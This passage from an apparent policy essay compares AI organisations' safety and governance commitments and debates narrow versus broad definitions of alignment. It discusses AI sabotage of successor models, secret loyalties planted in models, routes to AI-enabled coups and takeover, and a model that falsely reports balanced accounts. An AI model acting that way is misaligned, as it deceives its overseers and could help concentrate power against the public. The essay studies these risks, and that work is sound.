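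Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment if it has developed, or is about to develop, a model above its highest threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that Anthropic has contained the catastrophic risk, but the commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. OpenAI's promise to help a rival close to building AGI has a similar weakness because each company helps decide whether its own condition applies. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

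The same policy sets fairly exact thresholds, including one for AI that automates AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also cross it if AI progress became twice as fast as expected, and twice as fast as its quickest sustained pace without much help from AI, for reasons that probably include automation. For that stage, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. The same searches would then serve to catch both a model that sabotages its successor and a manager who secretly alters a model.

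Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop a developer's own chief executive from bypassing the company's usage rules. Few corporate safety documents consider that the chief executive might be a danger. But this recommendation is in the column of recommendations for the industry, so Anthropic has not promised to meet it unconditionally.

The ministry's surveillance does not match any of the scaling policy's thresholds, which cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems and automated research. Anthropic refers readers to its separate Usage Policy for other concerns, and it has also refused some military and surveillance uses. Anthropic thus acknowledges a gap in its scaling policy, as OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

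### Who can call Anthropic to account

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. If the argument that rivals pose similar risks is a major factor in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

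Outsiders have a smaller role. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. A full external review is required only when a report covers a model above the highest threshold and the public version omits important information. Roughly once a year another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company with unsafe models could pass it. Anthropic states this limit and does not present the review as evidence about Claude, so here it avoids conflating institutional governance with technical steering.

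Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* concedes that being a public benefit corporation does not make the company's directors directly accountable to stakeholders other than stockholders, a problem the trust is meant to help with. Anthropic says on the cover of its S-1 that the trust generally elects and removes a class of directors who make up a majority of the board. Ortutay's account makes that majority look less secure. The trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and ordinary stockholders elect three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to the appointment.

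Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The second judgement is useful because it treats governance and safety as needing different skills: trustees who are good at choosing directors might be poor at spotting a model that cheats on its tests. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety as well as in national security, public policy and social enterprise, and their power over external reviews gives them access to more expertise. The trust therefore has some role in safety, mostly requesting information and approving other people's work.

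Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*), so it now answers to public stockholders. In its long IPO filing, the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticised the filing for containing little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

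Such a filing exists to protect people buying shares, so its emphasis is unsurprising. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to what Chakravorti wants, but a member of the public who disagrees with one has no remedy under the policy comparable to the right of investors to sue over a misleading prospectus.

### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

In a 2025 paper on technical AGI safety and security, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguished four areas of risk but covered only technical approaches to two of them, misuse and misalignment. Misuse occurs when a user causes harm against the developer's intentions, and misalignment when an AI system knowingly does so. The other two are mistakes, where a system causes harm without realising it, and structural risks of the kind Dafoe described, where no single party is at fault.

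A reader therefore knows what the paper covers and what it leaves to others. Declaring one task largely out of scope also makes it hard to conflate the two. However, the definitions depend on what the developer intends, which has an odd consequence. If the supplier of the ministry's model knew about the unlawful surveillance and was happy to help, the harm would not go against the developer's intentions, so it would be neither misuse nor misalignment. It would hardly be structural either, since at least two parties are plainly at fault. The paper's scheme is useful for choosing technical defences, but someone judging the developer would need another one.

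DeepMind covers governance more fully in its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024 and in its third version by September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. A model that reaches one of these levels could do severe harm without extra safeguards, so the laboratory prepares a case that its safeguards are adequate, and an internal corporate body must accept this case before general release. Engineers supply the evidence and a committee makes the decision, so the division of labour is clear, but the committee belongs to the company that wants to release the model.

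Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and two co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 in a statement of a few short paragraphs. They described safe superintelligence as the most important technical problem of the time and as their only goal and only product. They said they would pursue safety and capability together, as technical problems for engineers and scientists to solve, and that their business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

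That last promise is the only part of the statement about governance. It concerns what might corrupt the company's work. The founders don't say what would happen to a superintelligence once somebody had built one, including whether the company would sell it, to whom, or whether a government could demand it. They don't claim that safe engineering would settle these questions, so the statement doesn't strictly conflate technical steering with governance. But it comes closer to doing so than the other developers' documents, because it presents the whole task as a technical problem with no hint of a second one, and a reader could easily take "safe" to mean safe in anyone's hands.

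The statement also does not explain the insulation itself. Investors in a company without a product have to wait for their returns, which may relieve its staff of quarterly targets. This does not mean that the investors will wait indefinitely, or that outsiders could tell when their impatience had started to affect safety.

### Research institutes that chose one task

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked on technical steering and institutional governance at different times. For years it described its work as foundational mathematical research to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. Like the invented mission statement about aligned AI that serves everyone, this description links technical work to an outcome for the world. MIRI's researchers justified this link by their belief that a superintelligence with the wrong goals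 would probably kill everyone, leaving no questions about access or fair distribution. Even if they were right, mathematics could at most have removed one obstacle to a positive impact.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that its priorities were now policy, public communication and research, in that order. It wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI still considered technical alignment important, but it had become pessimistic about researchers solving the problem in time and saw a halt as a way to give them longer. A new technical governance team began studying questions such as how countries could verify that others were keeping to an agreement. The team's research agenda of May 2025 compared a coordinated halt, which MIRI favours, with other government strategies, including a US-led national AI project.

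MIRI thus moved from technical steering to institutional governance while still treating them as separate tasks. It acts as though the world is at or near the pessimistic end of Anthropic's three scenarios, where the job is to persuade institutions to stop. The two organisations agree about what would follow if alignment were intractable, but disagree about how likely that is and whether building frontier models is an acceptable way to find out. Someone who expects alignment research to succeed within a few years could accept MIRI's distinction between the two tasks and still think its change of strategy mistaken.

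The change also gave MIRI a goal that is easier to observe. Anyone can see whether major governments have signed an agreement to halt, though it is harder to tell whether they are keeping it. MIRI does not control whether governments sign or comply, but others, mainly its board and donors, can hold it to account for the quality of its advice.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, has remained focused on technical steering. Its stated aim is to develop the concepts and techniques needed to redirect AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems. In Russell's approach, a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences and should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, so that it has a reason to watch people, ask them questions and let them switch it off.

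The word "provably" in "provably beneficial" sets an unusually strict standard, since a theorem either holds or fails, but "beneficial" makes the phrase risky. A proof can show that a system with certain properties will serve the preferences in a mathematical model of its users. It can't show that the model includes everyone the system affects, or that the people who buy the system will be the ones it was designed to serve. If a ministry buys it, for example, the system may serve the preferences of the ministry's analysts. The phrase describes a legitimate technical goal when it refers strictly to a property of the system under stated assumptions. In a funding appeal or a newspaper, readers could easily take it as a guarantee about society.

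The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) clearly works on institutional governance. It grew out of a programme at Oxford that Dafoe led, and it aims to help decision-makers through the transition to advanced AI by doing research and training people. It does not claim to build safe systems. Its account of Anthropic's scaling policy is typical of its work, since it examines what a developer has committed to and how the commitment has changed. GovAI's success is hard to measure, though for a different reason than success at technical steering. A government that adopts a sensible rule after reading GovAI's research might have adopted the same rule anyway.

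The AI Objectives Institute's purpose covers both technical steering and institutional governance, and it connects them in an unusual way by using AI as a tool for better governance. One of its projects, Talk to the City, uses language models to sort and summarise what large numbers of people say in a consultation. The engineering challenge is to report their opinions accurately. The officials who commissioned a summary could still ignore it even if it were perfectly accurate, so the project needs one test for the software and another for its influence.

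### A public body that funds steering

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI is. Its staff test models, often before release and with the developers' cooperation, but the institute is not a regulator and can't forbid a release based on what they find.

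Under its mission, the institute measures how systems behave, which is part of steering, and governments decide what to do about the results. The institute promises understanding, which a research body can deliver, and leaves safety to those with the power to act. Its 2025 research agenda stays within the same limits, covering research on risks such as cyberattacks and the loss of human control, along with technical work on safeguards and alignment.

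The institute also funds outside research on steering. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million for researchers working on how to keep advanced systems under control and behaving as intended. Individual projects could receive up to £1 million. The partners included other public bodies, charities, and companies such as Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

Governments have a good reason to fund this work, because developers may underinvest in research that benefits everyone, including their competitors. But the arrangement means that a body which informs public decisions about Anthropic's models also runs a fund that Anthropic supports. Even if this biases none of the body's tests, it raises a governance question that better alignment research would not resolve.

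Ministers are responsible to Parliament for the institute, so it is more democratically accountable than any of the companies. This accountability covers only the institute's own conduct and budget. If a developer released a dangerous model after the institute had warned about it, the institute would have done its job, though Parliament could ask the minister why nobody had the power to prevent the release.

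### How the answers vary

| Organisation and date of wording | Task it names | Work it pays for | What would show success | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023–2026 | Both, kept apart | Mostly steering, with some policy work | Published safety goals; no set measure of public benefit | Board, trust, founders and other stockholders |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Steering in the paper; both in the framework | Both, through research and internal review | An accepted case that safeguards are adequate | Google's internal bodies and its parent company |
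| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Steering | Steering | A safe superintelligence, with no test given | Its owners |
| MIRI, 2024–2025 | Both, with governance first | Mostly governance | An international agreement to halt | Board and donors |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Steering | Steering | Proofs, and a change of direction in AI research | Its university and funders |
| GovAI | Governance | Governance | Better-informed decisions | Board and donors |
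| AI Objectives Institute, 2024 | Both, kept apart | Tools for public deliberation, among other work | Accurate tools that institutions act on | Board and donors |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Steering, as evidence for governance | Testing and alignment research | Governments that understand the risks | Ministers, and through them Parliament |

The developers have the most power over both technical steering and institutional governance, and the most reason to describe that power favourably. Anthropic and DeepMind still separate the two tasks well in their longer documents, probably because a safety framework has to specify who tests a model and who approves it. The weakness in these documents is that the company usually fills both roles. Safe Superintelligence has published much less, and its short statement leaves readers to assume more.

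Most institutes work on either technical steering or institutional governance, but not both, which makes it easier for them to be clear. GovAI, for example, has no model whose good behaviour it could present as proof of good governance. The drawback is that institutes depend on others for their results, and a mission such as MIRI's can fail completely even if its staff do everything well. The British institute also depends on others, but its mission is only to supply evidence, so it can fulfil that mission even if others make bad decisions.

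These patterns come from eight hand-picked organisations, or nine if OpenAI is counted. All are well known and publish in English, and most have written much more about safety than Safe Superintelligence has. The sample leaves out Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer, as well as the many small groups whose whole public record is a paragraph on a website. Its documents may therefore be more careful than those of the field as a whole, and it cannot be used to estimate how common conflation is. That would require a full list of alignment organisations, a random sample from it, and at least two people judging each document independently.

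## The case for confining alignment to a system's behaviour

The Center for Human-Compatible AI works on steering and leaves governance to others. Some researchers would reserve the word "alignment" for steering. Under that definition, an organisation that promised aligned AI would be promising only that a system behaves in a certain way, and it would need other words for who gets the system and who benefits. The best-known version of this view comes from Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's language model alignment team and later headed the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

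### Christiano's definition

In 2018 Christiano wrote that an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The alignment problem is then how to build powerful systems with this property. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he called the property intent alignment. His example of a bad case was a system that wants a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

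Christiano called a system aligned if it is "trying" to do what its operator wants, and compared it to a human assistant who does their best for an employer. The assistant might buy apples, believing that the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned despite this mistake, and learning about the oranges would make them more useful but no more aligned.

The bookkeeping model that deleted entries and reported balanced accounts could have been either incompetent or misaligned. It was incompetent if it mistakenly treated deletion as a proper way to balance a ledger, and misaligned if it detected that the accounts did not balance but reported that they did. Its customers lost the same records either way, so the distinction may matter little to them.

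Christiano's definition leaves out more than competence. He separated getting a system to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is, so the definition does not settle what an operator ought to want or who the operator should be. It also does not cover how people use a working system. Some technical steering is excluded too. Locking a model in a secure computing environment limits the damage it can do without changing what it is trying to do, and Christiano counted that as a separate approach. A slightly broader definition could include all shaping and checking of behaviour and still fit the narrow view, as long as it excluded decisions about use.

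Christiano originally excluded the other problems because they seemed to him much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques. In the discussion under the post, he regretted putting it that way. He thought it wrong to use a definition to lower the priority of some research, and he no longer treated it as obvious that alignment mattered more than what he had left out. But he still thought that these were different problems, and that people should be able to discuss them and compare their value separately. This case for the definition is more modest and also better, because a person can accept it and still believe that governance is more urgent.

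A year later, Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) presented intent alignment as one part of a larger project of "making AI go well". Rohin Shah, summarising the talk, listed the other main parts as competence and coping with the effects of AI. In this scheme, policy work could help society handle those effects and make developers better able to pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a system safely. So even on the narrow view, engineers may need help from institutions before anyone uses their methods.

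### The division of labour

A manager can reasonably ask a team of engineers to make a model admit its mistakes, because the team controls the training data, the rewards and the tests, and can count how often the model hides an error that the team planted. Asking the team to make AI benefit everyone isn't sensible, since that depends mostly on things they don't control.

A bounded problem also lets people estimate what the work is worth. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano discussed a risk of about 10% from alignment failures, which excluded most of what people normally worry about. Thorough work might cut that to 5%, and one extra researcher might contribute a thousandth of the reduction, or a one in 20,000 chance of averting the failure. These are guesses, but even guesses would be much harder to make if the problem also included unemployment, war and the distribution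 of wealth.

It is more doubtful that anyone can solve the narrow problem. In the essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that talk of "solving alignment" makes little sense while every known method is unreliable. The better question is how aligned is enough, and nobody knows the answer. He also described a separate "assurance problem", which is finding out whether the training has worked. Developers train a model by trial and error, rewarding the behaviour they want, and this process doesn't reveal what goals the model has learned. Christiano defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, but a test records only what it did. A developer can therefore honestly report that its model behaved well under certain tests, but this doesn't establish that the model is aligned.

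The strongest step in the argument is that rules about how a system is used depend on steering it. Krueger's essay gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that had learned only to predict the next piece of text and did not follow instructions. To get a translation, users typed a list of English fruit names with their French equivalents, leaving the last one blank for the model to fill in. If a hospital had adopted GPT-3 and told it never to reveal a patient's address, the model would have treated that rule as more text to continue. The hospital could have enforced the rule only by punishing staff who broke it.

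Governance depends on technical steering only where a rule requires an AI system to obey it. A government can forbid a training run, or refuse a permit for the data centre, without relying on a model to behave well. The halt that MIRI favours is a rule of that kind.

The remaining step in the argument is that knowing how to train a model gives an engineer no special standing on questions such as obscenity law. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Christiano argues that success at alignment would leave developers free to decide whether their models produce sexual content or comment on politics. Customers would choose among the models, and legislators would decide what to restrict. Christiano had personal opinions about those decisions, but he did not consider it his business as an alignment researcher to push for any of them.

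Christiano's one exception was that developers should not build and deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. He would campaign against it and, if necessary, help states to intervene. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%. Although he defined alignment narrowly, he also worked on governance. At the time of his 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and was promoting responsible scaling policies.

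Christiano also worried that if companies presented extremely inoffensive chatbots as triumphs of alignment, people who disliked the chatbots might turn against alignment. A "vague public conflation between AI alignment and corporate policies" could then undermine efforts to prevent a catastrophe. One reader replied that this was already happening. Stability AI had retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data without sexual images, and some annoyed users had decided to train models of their own. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper agreed about the backlash but rejected the general idea that work on existential risks has little to do with present systems.

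### A bad principal

The obvious objection to this argument is that a model with perfect intent alignment would perfectly serve a ministry that monitors opposition meetings. Christiano has granted the point. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in an interview whether Russia or China could use published alignment methods for their own ends, he answered that the methods apply almost universally. He said that even a very authoritarian government now has to rely on a great many people, and that obedient AI could let one person run a society without them.

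Present models refuse some harmful requests, but they don't offer much protection. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it away. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gained power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those in which someone else lost power and the user gained none, and 23.6% of those in which the user took power from someone else. In this last group, refusals rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society, so even then the models gave at least some help with most requests.

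These figures are not failure rates, because taking power from someone can be innocent, as when a company wins a licence that a competitor now holds. A model that refused every such request would be useless to an opposition party. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and sent each request as a single message, without specifying how to achieve the goal, so a real conversation with a ministry might go differently.

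Defenders of the narrow view can reply that alignment is a relation, like loyalty, and that the definition has always left room to say whom a system is aligned with. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, uses the term for a model that someone has deliberately caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. Such a model is aligned with its hidden principal and misaligned with the customer who bought it. Calling it "aligned" without saying with whom would leave out the fact that the customer needs. Finding the hidden loyalty is a job for engineers, but they can't determine by testing whom the model ought to serve.

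Worse steering would not be a dependable defence either. A model that randomly failed to follow a ministry's orders would fail to follow a judge's order to stop just as often. If the ministry shouldn't have the model, the remedy is to refuse the sale or enforce the warrant requirement.

Developers can rely less on this reply when the abuse begins in the design. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces the development and use of six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. The features that helped authoritarian uses included gaps in regulation and staff who failed to carry out the human oversight that rules required. But some systems also encoded traits that identify members of vulnerable groups. An engineer who adds a field for ethnic origin has made a choice about governance, even if the field works as intended. This does not refute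 the definition, which never implied that intended behaviour was harmless, but it shows that the definition does not cover everything an engineer is responsible for.

### Whose intentions

"What the operator wants" favours the person with the account over the people the system affects, so it is not a neutral standard. Christiano's wording has also varied. In 2018 the system was to serve its operator, on AXRP it was to do what "we" want, and in 2022 it was to do what its designer wants. For the ministry's model, these could be, respectively, the officials, the public and the company that trained it.

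Designers and operators sometimes disagree about how a system should be used. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused to accept any restrictions. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Claude would have been aligned with its operator if it had followed the government's wishes, and with its designer if it had refused.

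Leaving the choice unmade doesn't make a system neutral. When Martorell and colleagues swapped the nationalities in their requests, the odds of refusal were about 16% lower when someone wanted to take power from the United States than when an American user wanted to take it from others. The difference was in the same direction for American and Chinese models. It was small, and it seems unlikely that any developer chose it.

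Christiano argues that engineering cannot remove the need to choose whom an AI serves. He thinks it implausible that people could build an AI able to pursue "humanity's overall values" but unable to pursue those of a smaller group. He would also rather see AI systems serve institutions that people can understand than have designers try to empower humanity through technical choices that most people can't follow. If the choice of whom to serve is political, that is a reason not to leave it to the team training the system. Other writers distinguish aimability, which is getting a system to pursue a given goal, from goalcraft, which is choosing the goal.

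One reader objected that moral progress might require a large and diverse population, in which case a small, isolated group might never develop coherent values for an AI to pursue. This is speculative, and a ministry could have its opponents watched without a mature moral philosophy.

Another argument is caution. Krueger distinguishes intent alignment from value alignment, in which a system acts on someone's values and may not wait for instructions. Discussing a post on AI-enabled coups, one commenter preferred intent alignment because people can still adjust the system afterwards, whereas a powerful system with badly chosen values might never let them. Another pointed out that developers already train models to refuse help with bombs, and would presumably want them to refuse help with a coup. A model that refuses its user to protect strangers isn't doing what the user wants. Under the narrow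 definition, it can be described only as aligned with whoever wrote the rule, which is accurate but leaves open whether the rule is good.

### Faster deployment and concentrated power

Better steering also makes AI systems easier to sell. GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks that made ChatGPT popular, but it took alignment techniques to turn that ability into a product anyone could use. The Gradient's 2023 essay *The Artificiality of Alignment* complained that alignment researchers were mostly solving the problem of "building a product that people will pay for". Christiano is a difficult source to rely on here, because he led the invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

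He acknowledged on the Dwarkesh Podcast that alignment makes AI more usable and so contributes to every other harm AI does. He thought that, on balance, slower development would be good and the rush after ChatGPT was probably bad, though it had also got governments talking. But he judged that alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. Unreliable models do hold back malicious users, but he considered this one of the least efficient ways to get that protection and thought it would be better to restrict computing power or stop making models more capable.

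The judgement depends on what else people would do with a delay. Christiano argued that if extra time were useful only for alignment research, then alignment research could hardly do net harm by using some of it. But governments can also use the time to agree on measurements, write rules and prepare for authoritarian abuse. He accepted that someone who thinks AI is harmful on balance, even without a takeover, could reasonably conclude that alignment research makes things worse. So the disagreement is about how large the takeover risk is and how well institutions would use the time, neither of which anyone has measured.

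Since 2025 a growing literature has examined how people could use obedient AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a summary of a report by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, describes several routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which each generation then builds into the next until the military is using models that have it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design. People attempting a coup might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

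Steering affects these routes differently. Audits, monitoring and protection against tampering could expose a secret loyalty, and would also help against an AI that pursued goals of its own. Robots that openly obey a general are intent-aligned with a bad principal, so better steering makes them more dangerous. Exclusive access depends on who holds the passwords. Alignment research therefore helps against secret loyalties but does little about the other routes, which is roughly what someone with a narrow definition of alignment should expect.

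A takeover could happen without looking like a coup. Qureshi, introducing a 2026 interview with Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes Hadshar's concern that courts, elections and strikes could continue on paper while losing their hold over an elite with vast numbers of AI workers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that concentrated power is not yet a catastrophe and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Spreading powerful systems widely has its own dangers, since they may be harder to monitor.

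People also disagree about whether one person's control of the world would be worse than an AI takeover. Davidson has argued that it might be. A commenter on his post replied that if it were only a tenth as bad and prevented an AI takeover, it could be the lesser evil, in which case work against coups might do harm. Davidson answered that most measures against coups do not raise the risk from AI. That seems right for audits and security but is less clear for measures that spread access to the strongest models.

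The more practical difficulty is that a division of labour needs people on both sides. The forum post *Extreme power concentration* describes a world in which AI reliably does what its operators want, then adds, "we're not done yet". Its author could name only three organisations that work mainly on the concentration of power, including the author's own, besides scattered work elsewhere. This informal count leaves out governance institutes whose work overlaps with the subject. Still, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* places the problem in its highest priority category, and an engineer who leaves it to others ought to check that enough people are working on it.

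### What the narrow view requires of a mission statement

Anyone who holds this view should claim only a result about behaviour and specify whose intentions the system follows. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its Superalignment team came fairly close by promising systems that follow human intent, but it did not specify which humans. The Center for Human-Compatible AI could keep its research unchanged and replace "provably beneficial" with "provably deferential to users' preferences under stated assumptions". Safe Superintelligence would have to explain whom its product will be safe for and who will control it.

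The statement should also identify who is responsible for the rest. A laboratory that sells models can name the committee that approves customers. A research group that publishes its methods has no such committee, but it can say that developers decide how to use them and that it has no power over those decisions. The statement can't assign a decision to a body that lacks the authority to make it. The British AI Security Institute, for example, has no authority over releases. If nobody has the power to prevent a misuse, the statement should say so.

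## The case for counting institutions as part of alignment

Alignment can be defined by the intentions of everyone a system affects, not only those of its operator. On this broad view, a system that serves its operator at other people's expense is misaligned with those people. The operator's engineers have little reason to correct that, so regulators and courts may have to. Some writers go further and treat these institutions as part of alignment.

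### Direct and social alignment

Whether a harm counts as a failure of direct alignment, with the operator's goals, or social alignment, with the interests of everyone affected, depends partly on what the operator wants. In one version of a story by Korinek and Balwit, Mark learns that his recommendation system polarises users and leaves it running. In a second version, he is dismayed, and they treat the same result as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and the harm are identical in both versions, so testing the software alone could not show which kind of failure occurred.

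The two kinds of alignment differ over externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. Surveillance imposes an externality on the people being watched, and a system that unfairly rejects loan applications imposes one on the applicants. Social alignment does not require operators to eliminate every such harm. A system that creates a lot of value but displaces some jobs may still be worth using, as long as someone has weighed the lost jobs against the value.

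Suppose a delivery company uses an AI system to plan its vans' routes and wants the most profitable plan. Plan A sends the vans through narrow residential streets. It earns the company 10 a day and costs other people 15 in accidents, noise and delays. Plan B keeps the vans on the main roads, which earns the company 6 a day and costs other people 1.

| Plan | Company earns | Others lose | Total for everyone | Company keeps if it pays for the harm |
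|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: residential streets | 10 | 15 | −5 | −5 |
| B: main roads | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| No deliveries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner with perfect direct alignment selects plan A, although everyone together would be better off with no deliveries. Better steering would not help and could make things worse. If the planner were so unreliable in narrow streets that plan A earned only 5, the company would choose plan B. Repairing the planner would bring plan A's earnings back to 10, so the company would switch to plan A and the total for everyone would fall from 5 to −5.

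Now suppose the city charges the company for the harm each plan does. The company would lose 5 on plan A and keep 5 on plan B, so it would choose B. The planner would still be doing what the company wants, and the company would not have to care about the residents. Korinek and Balwit point out that the revenue from such a charge can go to the people harmed.

Liability works in a similar way but depends on the courts. If residents can sue and recover their full losses with probability p, the company expects to keep 10 − 15p from plan A and 6 − p from plan B. It will prefer A whenever p is below 2/7, or about 29%, so a right to sue that succeeds one time in four would not change its choice.

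The city could instead ban vans from residential streets, which would have the same result for this company as a charge. Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes where a total ban would be excessive. For example, a second company, which delivers urgent medicines, might earn 25 from plan A and 6 from plan B while doing the same harm as the first. Under the charge it would keep 10 from plan A and 5 from plan B, so it would keep using the residential streets, and the total gain to everyone would be 10. A ban would reduce that gain to 5.

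All these remedies depend on someone knowing that the harm is 15. An operator may not know, and has little incentive to find out. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments for AI, modelled on the environmental assessments that governments require before building a highway or an airport.

### When people disagree about the harm

Measurement will not settle every dispute. Half the city might put the harm from plan A at 15, while the other half minds the noise less and puts it at 3. For the second group, plan A is worth 7 in total and beats plan B. Both groups still agree that plan B is better than no deliveries.

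Korinek and Balwit call a set of agreed rankings like this a partial ordering, and they think it is usually the most a society can provide. Majority votes can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some mild-looking conditions, no rule for combining people's rankings avoids such problems unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore count a system as socially aligned if its choices do not contradict the rankings people generally agree on. In the divided city, this standard would rule out cancelling the deliveries when plan B is available, but it would not rule out plan A.

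Korinek and Balwit hold that social alignment needs governance to enforce the norms people already share and to settle disputes where they share none, because better engineering does neither. They also want some rules to apply directly to AI systems as well as to operators. For example, a requirement to be unbiased may be easier to enforce on lending software than on hundreds of individual loan officers.

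General agreement is a risky standard, though. If nearly everyone in a country approved of watching a small opposition party, the interior ministry's surveillance of it would not contradict any shared ranking. Korinek and Balwit mention human rights as a common way to record what people agree on, but a right that depends on general agreement gives little protection to a group that most people dislike.

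The operator may also work to weaken the rules. The delivery company makes 10 a day without the charge and 5 with it, so it would gain by spending up to 5 a day to get the charge abolished. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) describes a real case in which Purdue Pharma successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors who prescribed its opioid OxyContin. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the corporations that own them, and that there is little hope of AI that serves human flourishing until those objectives change. That seems too strong, since the delivery company chose the better plan under the charge while still caring only about profit. But his example shows that the company and the city are unlikely to be evenly matched when they negotiate over the charge.

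### Who chooses the values

Before anyone can train the route planner to take residents into account, someone has to decide how much their interests should count. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, divides the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative part is which values, if any, to encode. Gabriel argues that researchers cannot finish the technical part and leave the normative part for later.

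One of Gabriel's reasons is that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. This fits moral theories that also maximise something, such as total happiness, better than it fits rights that no benefit can override. A reward can easily subtract 15 for harm to residents, but it is harder to encode a rule that the company may not endanger a child, however large the benefit. Gabriel made this argument cautiously, and it is less persuasive now that developers train models on written rules, because a rule can state a right as easily as a total to maximise. It is still uncertain whether a model will respect that right in an unfamiliar case.

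His other reason has held up better. Studying what people do cannot show what they ought to do, so having systems learn values from human behaviour does not remove the need to choose values, as some researchers hoped it would. Somebody must still decide whose behaviour to use and whether to include people who behave badly.

Gabriel also lists six things a system could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Engineers are familiar with the gap between instructions and intentions. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. But closing this gap does not solve the problem of a bad principal, and neither does giving the principal more information. An official at the ministry could be rational and fully informed but still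 want the opposition watched. Gabriel therefore favours principles that leave room for human direction but set limits on it.

Gabriel does not think anyone needs to find the true moral theory first, because people would still disagree about it. They need a fair way of choosing principles, and he considers three. The first looks for principles that people with different outlooks already share, such as human rights. The second asks what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs, a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. The third combines people's views through voting, discussion or another method of social choice. Each has gaps. Human rights, for example, mainly govern how states treat people, and it isn't obvious how to turn them into instructions for a route planner. Gabriel adds that whole societies have accepted serious injustices,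 so no procedure should tie AI too closely to present opinion.

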